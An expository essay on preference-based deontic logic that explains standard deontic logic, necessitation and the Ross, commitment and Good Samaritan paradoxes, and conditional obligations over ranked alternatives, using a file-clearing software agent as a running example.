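# Specifying permitted and obligatory actions for AI agents with preference-based deontic logic

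## What does a deontic logic say about an agent's duties?

Deontic logic (from the Greek *déon*, "what is binding") is the branch of logic that studies obligation, permission and prohibition. Deontic logicians take some duties and permissions as given and ask what follows from them, rather than trying to discover what anyone's duties are. For example, they ask whether a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each, or whether two separate permissions imply a permission to do both. The field's biennial conference, whose proceedings Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) edited as *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, draws logicians, computer scientists, AI researchers, linguists and lawyers, who all have some use for a language in which they can write down duties and compute their consequences.

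### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Three operators attach to a sentence p that describes an action. Op means that p is obligatory, Pp that p is permitted, Fp that p is forbidden. Any one of them suffices to define the other two. With O as the starting point, and ¬ for "not":

- Pp if and only if ¬O¬p
- Fp if and only if O¬p

An action is permitted when there is no duty to omit it, and forbidden when there is such a duty. Hilpinen and McNamara (2012), in *Deontic Logic*, trace these equivalences to fourteenth-century philosophers, who noticed that the obligatory, the permitted and the forbidden are related in the same way as the necessary, the possible and the impossible. Leibniz later used this analogy to define the obligatory as what is necessary for a good person to do, and the permitted as what is possible for a good person to do. The analogy is imperfect because whatever is necessary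 is true, but Op ("p is obligatory") does not imply p. As McNamara points out in his own survey, also titled *Deontic Logic*, agents violate their obligations.

Under this definition, an action is permitted if the agent has no duty to refrain from it, so obligatory actions are also permitted. An action that the agent may either do or omit is usually called "optional".

### Von Wright's acts and Hansson's alternatives

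Modern deontic logic began in 1951 with *Deontic Logic*, a paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (reprinted as von Wright 1956). Permission is its one undefined notion, and it applies to kinds of act, such as theft or smoking, rather than to individual thefts. The system has two main principles. The first is that doing A or B is permitted exactly when A is permitted or B is. For example, "speaking loudly or smoking" is permitted in a reading room if and only if at least one of the two is. The second is that either an act or its omission is always permitted, since nobody would call the same act both obligatory and forbidden. Von Wright did not add a principle that a tautologous act, one that an agent performs whatever she does (smoking or not smoking), is obligatory, because he found nothing in logic or ordinary language to settle the matter.

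The first principle gave him a method for deciding every question in the system. Two acts combine into four complete courses of conduct: both, only the first, only the second, or neither. With n acts there are 2ⁿ. The status of every compound act follows from which of these combinations are permitted. The second principle rules out only the case in which all of them are forbidden, which leaves fifteen possible codes for two acts.

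Later authors use those complete combinations in place of possible worlds. Each combination is an alternative, meaning a complete description of one course of action open to the agent. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (Hansson, 2002) distinguishes two senses of "possible world" that are easily confused. In metaphysics the phrase means a way that everything could be, including the weather and the galaxies, while in logic it means only a maximal consistent set of sentences, which settles every question the language can express without contradicting itself. Deontic logic needs only the second sense, and its language may be limited to describing what one individual does.

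Twelve years earlier, Hansson (1990) had built this restriction into his definitions in *Preference-Based Deontic Logic (PDL)*. Only actions by person i can be part of an answer to what i should do. Everything else is outside i's control and is treated as background. An alternative for i is therefore a maximal consistent set of statements about i's actions, and one may limit the alternatives further to those that i can carry out in practice. One can also consider several agents together, but Hansson warns that the verdicts may then change, since morality may require something of i considered alone that it does not require of i when i and j are considered together.

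### Standard deontic logic

Hilpinen and McNamara describe two changes that turned von Wright's system into what is now called standard deontic logic, or SDL. First, the operators came to apply to whole sentences instead of names of acts. This matters because it allows formulas that combine what an agent ought to do with what it does. The simplest description of a violation, Op ∧ ¬p, is such a formula, and McNamara notes that the 1951 system could not express it. The second change was to accept that tautologies are obligatory after all. This changes little, because in von Wright's own system nothing is obligatory unless the tautologous act is, so the new axiom excludes only codes that contain no obligations.

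Hansson lists three axioms for SDL, on top of ordinary propositional logic:

1. Op → ¬O¬p
2. Op ∧ Oq ↔ O(p ∧ q)
3. O(p ∨ ¬p)

The first is the consistency axiom, under which no agent has both a duty to do something and a duty to omit it. Read from left to right, the second axiom is agglomeration, the principle that if p is obligatory and q is obligatory, then doing both is obligatory. Read from right to left, it means that if doing both is obligatory, then each is obligatory. Von Wright left out the third axiom.

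The semantics is simpler still. From the set of alternatives, select a non-empty subset and call its members ideal. Then Op is true if and only if p holds in every ideal alternative. It follows from the definitions of P and F that Pp is true when p holds in at least one ideal alternative, and Fp when p holds in none. All three axioms drop out at once. If p holds throughout a non-empty set, ¬p cannot hold throughout it as well; p ∧ q holds throughout the set exactly when p does and q does; and a tautology holds everywhere. (The full theory gives each world an ideal set of its own, so that one can ask what ought to be obligatory. For one agent facing one choice, a single set is enough.)

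Suppose that a software agent has the task of clearing old files from a shared server. Let b stand for its backing the files up first, and w for its warning their owners. The server blocks any deletion with neither backup nor warning, so three of the four combinations are open:

| Alternative | Backs up (b) | Warns (w) | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | yes | yes | yes |
| A2 | yes | no | yes |
| A3 | no | yes | no |

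The agent makes a backup in both ideal alternatives, so Ob is true, and so is F¬b. It warns the owners in A1 but not in A2, so Pw and P¬w are both true and warning is optional. Pw is true even though the agent also warns the owners in A3, which is not ideal. In SDL, a permission to do something means only that at least one acceptable course of action includes it, not that every way of doing it is acceptable.

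Researchers still use standard deontic logic as a benchmark for other systems, but the word "standard" does not mean that it is widely accepted. Hilpinen and McNamara estimate that most researchers think at least one of its theorems is not a logical truth on some prominent reading of O.

### Where the ideal set comes from

The ideal alternatives are commonly taken to be the ones that someone has ranked highest. In the example, A1 and A2 tie for first place and A3 ranks below them. The ranking must be transitive and compare every pair of alternatives. At least one alternative must also rank at least as high as all the others, which is always true of a finite list. Defining obligations by the top-ranked alternatives again yields SDL.

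Logicians long took for granted that "truth in all ideal worlds" and "truth in the best-ranked worlds" give the same theory of unconditional duties. Goble (2003), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I*, noticed that nobody seemed to have published a direct proof, and supplied one. He counts p as obligatory when p is true in some world and in every world at least as good as that one. This definition doesn't require a best world, so it works even if worlds keep improving forever. SDL is sound and complete for this semantics, which means that its theorems are exactly the formulas that hold under every such ranking. Goble's proof also shows that ranking worlds more finely than ideal and not ideal adds no theorems. Conversely, any set of ideal worlds can be turned into a ranking by placing its members above the rest.

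The ranking shows how demanding that theory can be. Suppose the agent's designers come to think A1 is slightly better than A2, because owners like to know what happens to their files. A2 then falls out of the top tier and Ow becomes true, so what was a courtesy is now a duty. Hansson in 1990 named this feature perfectionism, meaning that an act is wrong unless it is compatible with the best. A designer can soften it by ranking more coarsely or by counting everything above some acceptable level as ideal. Either way, something is still obligatory exactly when it is true in every member of a selected set of alternatives. We will call any semantics that defines obligation this way an all-worlds semantics.

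### Why every all-worlds semantics validates necessitation

Necessitation, also called inheritance, is the principle that if p is obligatory and p logically implies q, then q is obligatory. This principle has a two-line proof.

1. Suppose Op, and suppose that p logically implies q. By the definition of O, p holds in every selected alternative.
2. Each alternative is consistent and complete, so q holds wherever p does. Hence q holds in every selected alternative, which is to say Oq.

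The proof does not depend on how the set was selected, so choosing wiser ideals or ranking the alternatives more humanely would not affect it. If "some" replaces "every", the same reasoning shows that a permission to do p extends to whatever p implies. Necessitation also follows from the axioms. If p implies q, then p is logically equivalent to p ∧ q, so Op gives O(p ∧ q), and the right-to-left half of the second axiom gives Oq. Anyone who wants to reject necessitation but still let logically equivalent sentences replace one another must therefore give up that half of the axiom.

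The principle that an agent has a duty to do whatever its duties logically entail has odd consequences, which are reasons to want a logic without it. In Hansson's example, a duty to take a boat without its owner's consent and to rescue a drowning person implies a duty to take the boat without consent. Taking the boat is a side-action, which is something an agent does as a part, a means or a logical consequence of doing what it is required or permitted to do.

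### Ranking alternatives and ranking actions

A preference-based semantics derives obligations from a ranking, but the ranking can be of different things. The constructions above rank whole alternatives. Hansson proposes ranking single actions instead, arguing that these are what people have duties to do. Alternatives exclude one another, since the agent will follow exactly one of A1, A2 and A3, whereas single actions can overlap. For example, b occurs in both A1 and A2, and "b and w" is itself an action with its own place in the ranking. A rule that derives duties from a ranking of single actions doesn't have to select a set of alternatives first, so the two-line proof no longer applies automatically.

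Single actions are harder to compare, however. Warning the owners gives them a chance to rescue their work if the agent has not made a backup, but may only clutter their inboxes if it has. Hansson pointed out in 1990 that which of two actions is better can depend on what else the agent does, and that people have less firm intuitions about the value of negations ("not warning") and disjunctions ("warning or backing up") than about the value of complete courses of action. He therefore preferred to start from a ranking of alternatives and derive a ranking of actions from it, which leaves the problem of finding a good way to derive it.

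### What a specification for an agent has to deliver

An agent that acts on a deontic logic first needs to learn from it which actions it must take. SDL expresses these obligations as formulas of the form Op, and its consistency axiom ensures that they never conflict. The agent in the example satisfies all its obligations by following any ideal alternative.

An agent also needs to know what it may do. Von Wright observed that choices can be permitted individually but forbidden in combination. For example, someone may be free to promise a gift or not, and free to give it or not, but still be forbidden to promise it and then not give it. An agent that checked its permissions one at a time could therefore combine permitted choices into a forbidden course of action.

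A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies once another has been violated. If the server's block is removed, the agent has a fourth alternative, in which it neither makes the backup nor warns the owners. If it has already failed to make the backup, it should surely warn them. But the rule for O depends only on alternatives in the ideal set, and both A3 and the new alternative lie outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* recount a similar, well-known case from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot, in which a housing community ought to have no dog, but if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign warning of it. SDL can express the violation as Op ∧ ¬p, but its ideal set doesn't determine the next best course. A ranking with more than two tiers can place A3 above the new alternative, so that the best course of action without a backup includes the warning.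 Logicians call the resulting duty to warn a conditional obligation and write it O(w/¬b).

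## What are the three paradoxes, and do they refute standard deontic logic?

Under necessitation, every logical consequence of a duty is also a duty. Hansson traces most of the well-known paradoxes of deontic logic to this principle. Each starts from an undisputed duty and uses a logical implication to derive one that nobody would accept. For an artificial agent, the practical question is what would happen if it added the derived duty to its task list and carried it out without considering the original duty.

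### Ross's paradox

The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross published the oldest of the paradoxes in 1941, in a paper called "Imperatives and Logic". His example was about commands. Someone told to slip a letter into the letter-box cannot infer a command to slip it into the letter-box or burn it. Restated as obligations in SDL, the inference takes three steps:

1. O(mail): the agent ought to mail the letter.
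2. "The agent mails the letter" logically implies "the agent mails the letter or burns it", because a disjunction is true whenever one of its parts is.
3. By necessitation, O(mail ∨ burn).

The derived obligation holds even though the agent burns the letter in none of the ideal alternatives.

An agent that took O(mail ∨ burn) as a task could complete it by burning the letter, which would make the original duty to mail it impossible to fulfil. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, object to the inference because an agent that has failed to mail the letter can satisfy the derived obligation by burning it. (ASP is answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules.) By the same inference, a file-clearing agent with a duty to back up the files would have a duty to back them up or wipe the disk.

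A duty containing "or" can be perfectly reasonable, so the word alone doesn't explain Ross's paradox. *A semantics for obligations* (2008) gives the example of a duty to call an ambulance or give first aid after an accident. The paper instead uses a version of Ross's case with two independent duties, to post a letter and to water the plants. The first duty implies that one ought to post the letter or *not* water the plants, which an agent can satisfy by letting the plants die. In *The best we can (expect to) get?*, von Fintel (2012) gives a milder version with no disjunction. If you ought to invite Professor Edgington, who is an expert on conditionals, then you ought to invite some expert on conditionals. An agent that received only the second instruction might well invite the wrong person. In all these cases, the derived sentence is weaker than the original, so more actions make it true,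 and some of the additional ones are bad.

Hansson adds a case in which both halves of the disjunction are real duties. A parent of two ought to give the older child enough to eat and ought to do the same for the younger. In SDL it follows that the parent ought to feed one or the other, which the parent could do while letting the other starve.

### The paradox of commitment

The logician Arthur Prior described the paradox of commitment in 1954, in "The Paradoxes of Derived Obligation". It concerns the material conditional, the "if" of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false or its second part is true. This means that "steal → run over" is just another way of writing "¬steal ∨ run over". The derivation goes as follows:

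1. O(¬steal): the agent ought not to steal this car.
2. "¬steal" logically implies "¬steal ∨ run over".
3. By necessitation, O(¬steal ∨ run over), which is the same as O(steal → run over).

In ordinary English, the last line seems to mean that if you steal the car, you ought to run over a pedestrian. It has the same logical form as Ross's paradox, with "not stealing" in place of "mailing" and "running someone over" in place of "burning".

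The derived obligation is harmless as long as the agent doesn't steal the car, because not stealing satisfies it. Once the agent has stolen the car, it can satisfy the obligation only by running someone over. The same derivation also yields O(steal → ¬run over), so after a single theft, an agent that treated these formulas as tasks would have, for every possible action, both a task to do it and a task to refrain from it. The formulas themselves are consistent. "If steal, then run over" and "if steal, then don't run over" are both true when nobody steals, and together they are equivalent to "don't steal".

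The paradox matters to designers because they want to write commitments of this kind, such as "if the agent has made no backup, it ought to warn the owners". Von Wright tried to analyse commitment with a material conditional in 1951, but McNamara considers the attempt a failure.

### The Good Samaritan and the Knower

Prior's second paradox, from his 1958 essay "Escapism", is named after the Good Samaritan, who helps the victim of a robbery. The Samaritan can help a robbed man only if a man has been robbed.

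1. O(robbed ∧ help): it ought to be that a thief has robbed the man and the Samaritan helps him.
2. "Robbed ∧ help" logically implies "robbed".
3. By necessitation, O(robbed): there ought to be a robbed man.

An agent that adopted this as a task would have a reason to arrange a robbery. By the same reasoning, a security program with a duty to report the intrusion on a network would have a duty to ensure that an intrusion occurred, and the easiest way to do so might be to leave a port open.

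This paradox is worse than the other two because its conclusion conflicts with a duty that everyone accepts. Robbery is wrong, so O(¬robbed) is true. O(robbed) and O(¬robbed) together violate SDL's consistency axiom. A designer who writes both that nobody ought to rob the man and that the Samaritan ought to help the robbed man has therefore written an inconsistent specification. As Hatschka and colleagues describe, a pair of contradictory obligations in SDL makes everything obligatory.

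Lennart Åqvist's Knower paradox of 1967 relies on the principle that only what is true can be known. It follows that if a police officer ought to know that Smith robbed Jones, then Smith ought to rob Jones. By the same reasoning, an agent with a duty to know about every theft in a warehouse would have a duty to ensure that the thefts took place.

### An agent that meets all its obligations never burns the letter

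The best argument for keeping necessitation is that derived obligations cannot mislead an agent that fulfils all its obligations together. If p implies q, adding Oq to a list that already contains Op doesn't change which alternatives satisfy the whole list.

Suppose that the agent can mail the letter, burn it or leave it on the desk, that it can do only one of these, and that only mailing is ideal. Leaving aside tautologies and different ways of writing the same thing, it has three obligations:

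| What the agent does | O(mail) | O(¬burn) | O(mail ∨ burn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mails the letter | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |
| Burns the letter | violated | violated | fulfilled |
| Leaves it on the desk | violated | fulfilled | violated |

Only mailing the letter fulfils all three. The list is meant to be read as a whole, so an agent that burns the letter and reports "mail or burn" as done is wrong to consider that item alone.

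An old interpretation of SDL makes this argument more precise. In the 1950s Stig Kanger and Alan Ross Anderson independently defined obligation in terms of necessity. As McNamara sets out their approach, p is obligatory if and only if meeting all normative demands necessitates p. Equivalently, p is obligatory when omitting it guarantees that the agent has violated some demand. By this definition "mail or burn" is obligatory, because an agent that does neither has failed to mail the letter. Burning the letter satisfies this derived obligation but does not show that the agent has met all its demands, because a derived obligation is meant to be a necessary condition for meeting them, not a sufficient one.

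Knowing the necessary conditions of an obligation is useful. A driver who ought to stay below 65 miles per hour also ought to stay below 100, so an inspector who can measure only whether cars exceed 100 can still identify some violations. The example comes from *‘Ought’ and Resolution Semantics* (Cariani, 2013). Cariani rejects necessitation but agrees that any good theory must explain why the lower limit supports the higher one. He also points out that you ought to feed your pets, although some ways of feeding them, such as giving them poisoned food, are forbidden. Necessitation explains this easily, because you ought to give them food that isn't poisonous, and that implies giving them food.

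The argument is weak because it assumes full compliance. If the post office is closed, the first row of the table is no longer available. An agent that then tried to fulfil as many obligations as it could would be indifferent between burning the letter and leaving it on the desk, since each fulfils exactly one. In a more everyday case from Hansson, you ought to come to a conference, and you ought not to come unannounced. SDL implies that you ought to give notice that you will come. This is good advice if you do come, but announcing yourself and then staying away is not a partial success, and Hansson denies that you have a separate duty to give notice.

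### True but misleading to assert

The second part of the defence is that a sentence can be true but odd to say. Ralph Wedgwood argued in 2006 that "you ought to mail the letter or burn it" is such a sentence, because the speaker could have said something more informative, "you ought to mail the letter". This applies the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that speakers should give as much information as the conversation needs, known as the maxim of quantity. Cariani, who quotes Wedgwood's argument, finds the same view in Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen's introduction to deontic logic, written around 1970. He compares it with an example that doesn't involve duty. If everyone in a room is Italian, then it is true that everyone in it is Italian or French, but anyone who said so would give the impression of not knowing that they were all Italian.

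A hearer also concludes from the sentence about the letter that either action will do. Linguists call this an implicature, a conclusion that hearers draw from a speaker's choice of words and not from their literal meaning. Von Fintel believes that this implicature makes Ross's inference sound wrong. He adds that rejecting necessitation would not by itself explain why people hear "mail or burn" as leaving them the choice. Those who reject it therefore still need an account of the implicature, and once they have one, they no longer need to reject necessitation.

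He supports this with standard tests for implicature. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. For example, if asked whether John ought to wear a tie or a scarf to an interview, she can answer that he certainly ought to, and in fact he ought to wear a tie. She can also state an implicature explicitly without sounding repetitive, for instance by adding that John is free to choose between the two.

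Von Fintel also draws direct evidence for necessitation from negated sentences. If a duty to bring wine implies a duty to bring alcohol, then someone with no duty to bring alcohol has no duty to bring wine. English speakers seem to reason this way, because it sounds incoherent to tell guests that they don't have to bring alcohol but do have to bring wine. It is just as incoherent to say that nobody has to wear a tie or a scarf but some people have to wear a tie. If necessitation were invalid, both statements should be as acceptable as refusing to infer "mail or burn" from "mail". The word "any" gives further support. According to the standard theory, "any" occurs where one can reason from the general to the specific, and it occurs naturally in "you don't have to bring any alcohol".

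*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) dismisses Ross's paradox for a different reason. It treats "the letter is posted or burned" as a claim about how to mail a letter, and argues that there is no basis for including burning as a method. But in its encoding, the unwanted rule states that mailing a letter brings about burning it, which is a false factual claim, whereas Ross's disjunction follows from mailing by logic alone. A programmer needn't write such a rule, as the paper argues, but that doesn't settle whether the disjunction is obligatory.

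### Cariani's tests and von Fintel's answer

Cariani thinks his own tests count against the implicature account. Denying a sentence normally denies its literal meaning, not its implicatures. It makes no sense to say "I doubt that everyone is Italian or French; in fact, everyone is Italian", because if everyone is Italian, then everyone is Italian or French. But Cariani finds nothing wrong with doubting that Lynn "ought to either wear a tie or a scarf" and adding that she ought, in fact, to wear a scarf. If he is right, the speaker is denying that Lynn has a choice, so the choice must be part of the sentence's literal meaning.

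His second test uses retractions. Sam says that according to the rules of bridge, you ought to follow suit or play the king of trumps. Joan replies that the rules require you to follow suit no matter what, and Sam admits that what he said was wrong. But by necessitation Sam's statement was true, so he had nothing to retract.

Von Fintel replies that speakers also retract statements because of a false implicature. Someone who says that Jane is in the kitchen or the living room, and then learns that she never goes into the kitchen, can say "I guess what I said was wrong". As for the doubt about Lynn, "ought" behaves strangely under negation, since "I doubt that you ought to go" tends to mean "I think you ought not to go". He therefore repeats the test with "have to", which combines normally with "not". Saying that Lynn doesn't have to wear a tie or a scarf, and then that she has to wear a scarf,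 sounds contradictory, as it should if necessitation is valid. This is the better test, and on the linguistic evidence von Fintel has the stronger case.

It is less clear that von Fintel's argument helps someone writing a specification. He remarks that deontic logicians will probably have to give up necessitation, because they typically leave implicature, presupposition and shifts of context out of their formal models. The pragmatic defence is that a hearer who understands conversation will not burn the letter, because no sensible speaker would say "mail or burn" when only mailing was allowed. But a program that receives the formula O(mail ∨ burn) from a theorem prover has no speaker whose choice of words could rule out burning.

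Language models do interpret English, and *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five of them accept Ross's inference. One problem asked whether "you must tell the truth or lie" follows from "you must tell the truth". The models tended to accept the inference, which the benchmark marked as wrong but the pragmatic defence would count as right. All five models are from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. The best of them, GPT-4o, improved from 84% to 97% accuracy over all the single-premise problems about duty and permission when the prompt included one solved example of each pattern. This suggests that a model can pick up whichever convention its prompt demonstrates. The test covered only which conclusions follow from a premise, and a model that accepts "tell the truth or lie" as a valid conclusion need not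 treat it as permission to lie.

### What replaces necessitation?

Critics of necessitation have to supply a meaning for "ought" under which necessitation fails. Frank Jackson suggested one in 1985. In Wedgwood's summary, "it ought to be that p" means roughly that things would be better if p were the case than if it were not. This works well for the Good Samaritan. Given that the robbed man is lying in the road, things would be better if the Samaritan helped him, so the Samaritan ought to help. But things would also be better if there had been no robbery, so it is false that there ought to have been one.

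Jackson's proposal handles Ross's paradox less well. Cariani points out that whether "mail or burn" is obligatory then depends on which of the two the agent would do if it did either. If the agent would mail the letter, "mail or burn" describes a good outcome and remains obligatory, but intuitions about Ross's inference don't depend on what the agent would do. Wedgwood also objects that people often say that something ought to be the case when it is only a small part of everything that ought to be the case. For example, "You ought to feed your pets" is true even of an owner who would feed them something harmful.

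Daniel Lassiter's 2011 account uses expected value, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probability. As von Fintel reports it, p ought to be the case if its expected value is significantly higher than the average for the relevant alternatives. A real chance of burning the letter lowers the expected value of "mail or burn", so Ross's inference can fail. But if burning is very unlikely, the expected value of "mail or burn" is almost as high as that of mailing alone, so it is still obligatory.

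Von Fintel also argues that this account implies duties that nobody has. Suppose you must apologise to a friend while looking him in the eye, and driving to see him would work as well as a video call. Every other way of apologising is far worse. Both options are well above the average, so under Lassiter's rule you ought to drive over and you ought to call, and a program that followed the rule would apologise twice. Intuitively, you only have a duty to do one or the other.

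Cariani's semantics ranks options, which are mutually exclusive courses of action described in only as much detail as the context requires. For example, a student named Joan might have the options of attending class, staying home or burning down the philosophy department. A benchmark in the ranking separates permissible options from impermissible ones. "Joan ought to do p" is true if the options settle whether she does p, she does p in every top-ranked option, and no option in which she does p falls below the benchmark. "Joan ought to attend class" is therefore true, but "Joan ought to attend class or burn down the department" is false because arson falls below the benchmark.

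This result is appealing, and it makes arson count against the disjunction however unlikely Joan is to commit it. But it also makes duties depend on how finely one divides the options. "You ought to feed your pets" is true as long as "feed them" is a single option. If someone lists "feed them poisoned food" separately, feeding the pets includes an impermissible option, and the sentence becomes false. People rarely consider poison in ordinary conversation, but a planning program that enumerates every action it could take would routinely include such options, so its general duties would disappear.

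Rejecting Ross's inference creates a further problem. Suppose that O(mail) is true, O(mail ∨ burn) is false, and permission keeps its usual definition, under which an agent may do whatever it has no duty to omit. Since the agent has no duty to mail or burn the letter, it is permitted to do neither, even though it is forbidden not to mail it. An agent that looked up this permission could use it to justify ignoring its duty. Cariani recognizes the problem and gives up the definition, so the absence of a duty to do p no longer implies a permission to omit p. Someone who drops necessitation must either do the same or explain how an agent can use its permissions safely.

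Dowell and Bronfman have since argued, in *Flexible Contextualism, Contrastivism, Inheritance, and Iffy ‘Ought’s*, that solving these puzzles doesn't require rejecting necessitation, and that rejecting it creates new puzzles for Cariani. *Coarse deontic logic* develops a family of formal systems from Cariani's proposal and from a criticism by Dowell and Bronfman.

A programmer can simply not derive the disjunction, as Hatschka and colleagues do for Ross's letter, but that alone does not stop the agent from burning the letter. Their program penalizes any solution in which mailing is not obligatory, and it has no rule that produces O(mail ∨ burn). The solver finds two solutions. Neither contains a duty to burn the letter, but in one of them the agent burns it anyway, because nothing in the program prohibits burning it. Excluding that solution requires another rule, that the agent cannot both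 mail the letter and burn it.

### How far the defence reaches

The arguments about particular cases raise the question of why anyone believed in necessitation. McNamara shows how closely deontic logic followed the logic of necessity when the field took shape in the 1950s, and Hansson titled a 1988 paper "Deontic Logic Without Misleading Alethic Analogies" ("alethic" refers to necessary and possible truth). The principle is beyond dispute for necessity, since if p must be true, so must anything that p implies, but it does not follow that the same holds for duties. Kanger and Anderson's definition does make obligation a kind of necessity, but McNamara suspects that it is circular as an analysis, because the phrase "all normative demands are met" already contains the idea of an obligation. The definition shows that necessitation holds for the necessary conditions of full compliance, but critics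 dispute whether those conditions are duties.

The defence is most successful against Ross's paradox. "Mail or burn" is a necessary condition of doing everything right, the conversational explanation fits the English evidence, and an agent that checks whole courses of action against all its obligations will mail the letter. Designers need to ensure that the agent checks its obligations together, and that it doesn't also use those obligations to decide which failure is the least bad.

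The defence does remove the absurd conclusion from the paradox of commitment. O(steal → run over) means only that in every ideal alternative the agent either doesn't steal the car or runs someone over, which is trivially true if it never steals the car in any of them. Even after a theft, O(run over) does not follow from this formula in SDL, because the theft doesn't change the ideal alternatives. The paradox arises when someone reads the formula as advice for an agent that has stolen the car. But the defence leaves SDL with no way to express such advice. If the agent ought to make a backup, then O(¬backup → warn) and O(¬backup → ¬warn) are both true, so neither can guide an agent that has made no backup. That requires a conditional obligation, O(warn/¬backup), which is not a formula of SDL.

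The pragmatic defence is least convincing for the Good Samaritan. "There ought to be a robbed man" sounds false rather than true but incomplete, and there ought not to be one. A defender of SDL can point out that nobody robs anyone in an ideal alternative, so O(robbed ∧ help) is false and O(robbed) does not follow. But then SDL contains no duty to help the man either. If we consider only the alternatives in which the robbery has happened, we recover the duty to help, but we also get O(robbed), because the man is robbed in all of them.

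The linguist Paul Portner offers a better solution, which Cariani finds convincing and which doesn't rely on implicature. In "someone ought to help John, who was injured in a robbery", the speaker takes the injury for granted, and only the helping falls within the scope of "ought". A designer can get the same effect by following Hansson's rule that an agent's alternatives describe only its own actions. The thief's behaviour is then part of the background, and no formula about the Samaritan's duties mentions it. The same rule solves the Knower, provided that the agent doesn't commit the thefts itself.

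The rule does not help when the wrong is the agent's own act. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) discusses such a case, Forrester's paradox, in which one ought not to kill, but anyone who does kill ought to kill gently. Killing gently implies killing, so if an agent that is going to kill has a duty to do it gently, necessitation gives it a duty to kill. We cannot treat the killing as a background fact that someone else caused, and the same is true of taking the borrowed boat, which the agent has to do itself.

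## What changes when obligations are conditional and worlds are ranked?

An agent that has already violated a duty gets no guidance from SDL, which treats all non-ideal alternatives alike.

Sven Danielsson in 1968 and Bengt Hansson in 1969 therefore made obligation conditional and based it on a ranking of whole alternatives. (Bengt Hansson is not Sven Ove Hansson, who wrote the 1990 and 2002 papers on preference-based logic.) David Lewis and Lennart Åqvist developed the approach further. *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* (Parent, 2021) surveys the resulting systems.

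### Duties at the best remaining alternatives

A p-alternative is an alternative in which p is true. The new operators work as follows:

- O(q/p), "q is obligatory given p", is true if and only if q is true in all the best p-alternatives.
- P(q/p), "q is permitted given p", is true if and only if q is true in at least one of them.

An unconditional duty Oq is the special case in which the condition is a tautology, so that every alternative meets it.

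The condition may concern the agent's conduct, as when the file-clearing agent must warn the owners if it has made no backup, O(w/¬b). It may also concern what someone else did, as when an agent must help a man if a thief has robbed him. The alternatives must therefore describe some circumstances as well as the agent's conduct.

Roderick Chisholm's 1963 example started the study of contrary-to-duty obligations. A man ought to go to help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four sentences seem consistent and independent, but as van der Torre and Tan (2000) recount in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, Chisholm showed that in SDL they either contradict each other or follow from one another. In Parent's ranking, going and telling is best, telling and then staying at home is worst, and the other two combinations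 lie in between. The best alternative overall includes going, the best one with going includes telling, and the best one without going includes not telling. All three duties therefore hold at once, even though the man stays at home.

This solution works only because two inferences are invalid. The first is factual detachment, which infers Oq from O(q/p) and p. The man isn't going, but it doesn't follow that he has an unconditional duty not to tell, because he tells in the best alternative overall. The second is strengthening of the antecedent, which infers O(q/p ∧ r) from O(q/p). The man's unconditional duty to tell doesn't imply a duty to tell if he stays at home.

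An agent therefore has to choose which condition to use when it looks up its duties. A program that used only its unconditional duties would tell the neighbours to expect a visitor even when the visitor is not going to come.

### What the ranking has to provide

The definition gives sensible results only if at least one p-alternative is best. If none is, "q is true in all the best p-alternatives" is trivially true for every q, so everything is obligatory given p. The limit assumption rules this out. Its simplest form requires that some p-alternative is best whenever p is possible. A stronger form, called smoothness, requires every p-alternative to be one of the best or to rank below one of them.

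"Best" can also mean two things. An optimal p-alternative is at least as good as every other p-alternative, while a maximal one is a p-alternative that no other is better than. Suppose the file-clearing agent can back up to a nearby server, which is quicker, or a remote one, which is safer, and its designers have not decided whether speed or safety matters more. Both options are maximal, but neither is optimal. If "best" means maximal, the agent ought to use one of the two servers. If it means optimal, there is no best alternative, so the agent has a duty to do everything, including wiping the disk. A designer with an incomplete ranking should therefore choose the maximal reading. The two readings agree when the ranking is total, meaning that it compares every pair of alternatives.

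Åqvist reconstructed Bengt Hansson's ideas as three axiom systems of increasing strength. The table gives the conditions on the ranking under the maximal reading:

| System | Characteristic principle | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| E | p is obligatory given p; necessitation and agglomeration hold under any fixed condition | any |
| F | E, plus: if p is possible, whatever is obligatory given p is also permitted given p | some p-alternative is best whenever p is possible |
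| G | F, plus: if q is permitted and r obligatory given p, then r is obligatory given p ∧ q | smooth, transitive and total |

F rules out conflicting duties under any condition that can occur, whereas in E a single conflict makes everything obligatory under the same condition. A 2025 logic builds on F by adding explicit permissions. G adds rational monotony, the principle that doing something permitted leaves the agent's other duties unchanged. A system between F and G has a weaker principle, cautious monotony, under which fulfilling one duty never cancels another.

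A stricter ranking does not always produce a stronger logic. Parent reports that requiring the ranking to be total, meaning that it compares every pair, adds no theorems to E or F. Under the maximal reading, transitivity without totality adds none either. But an agent that chooses from a finite list using a transitive, total ranking satisfies all the conditions for G.

Each of these systems is decidable, so a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem. Parent also describes an encoding of E in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Designers can test a specification for consistency by using Isabelle's model finder to search for a ranking that makes all the specified duties true.

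### The stolen car

In the paradox of commitment, a duty not to steal a car seemed to imply that a thief ought to run someone over. Suppose that the agent has three alternatives, ranked from best to worst:

1. It leaves the car alone.
2. It steals the car and drives carefully.
3. It steals the car and runs over a pedestrian.

The agent drives carefully in the best alternative where it steals the car, so O(drive carefully/steal) is true and O(run someone over/steal) is false. The duty not to steal still holds, because the agent doesn't steal the car in the best alternative overall.

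The troublesome formula, O(steal → run over), is still true, since nobody steals the car in the best alternative. But it no longer looks like a duty for thieves, because the logic has a separate formula for conditional duties. Even in E, a conditional duty implies the material one, so O(drive carefully/steal) implies O(steal → drive carefully). In G, the reverse inference is valid only when the condition is permitted. Stealing is forbidden, so we can't derive O(run over/steal) from O(steal → run over).

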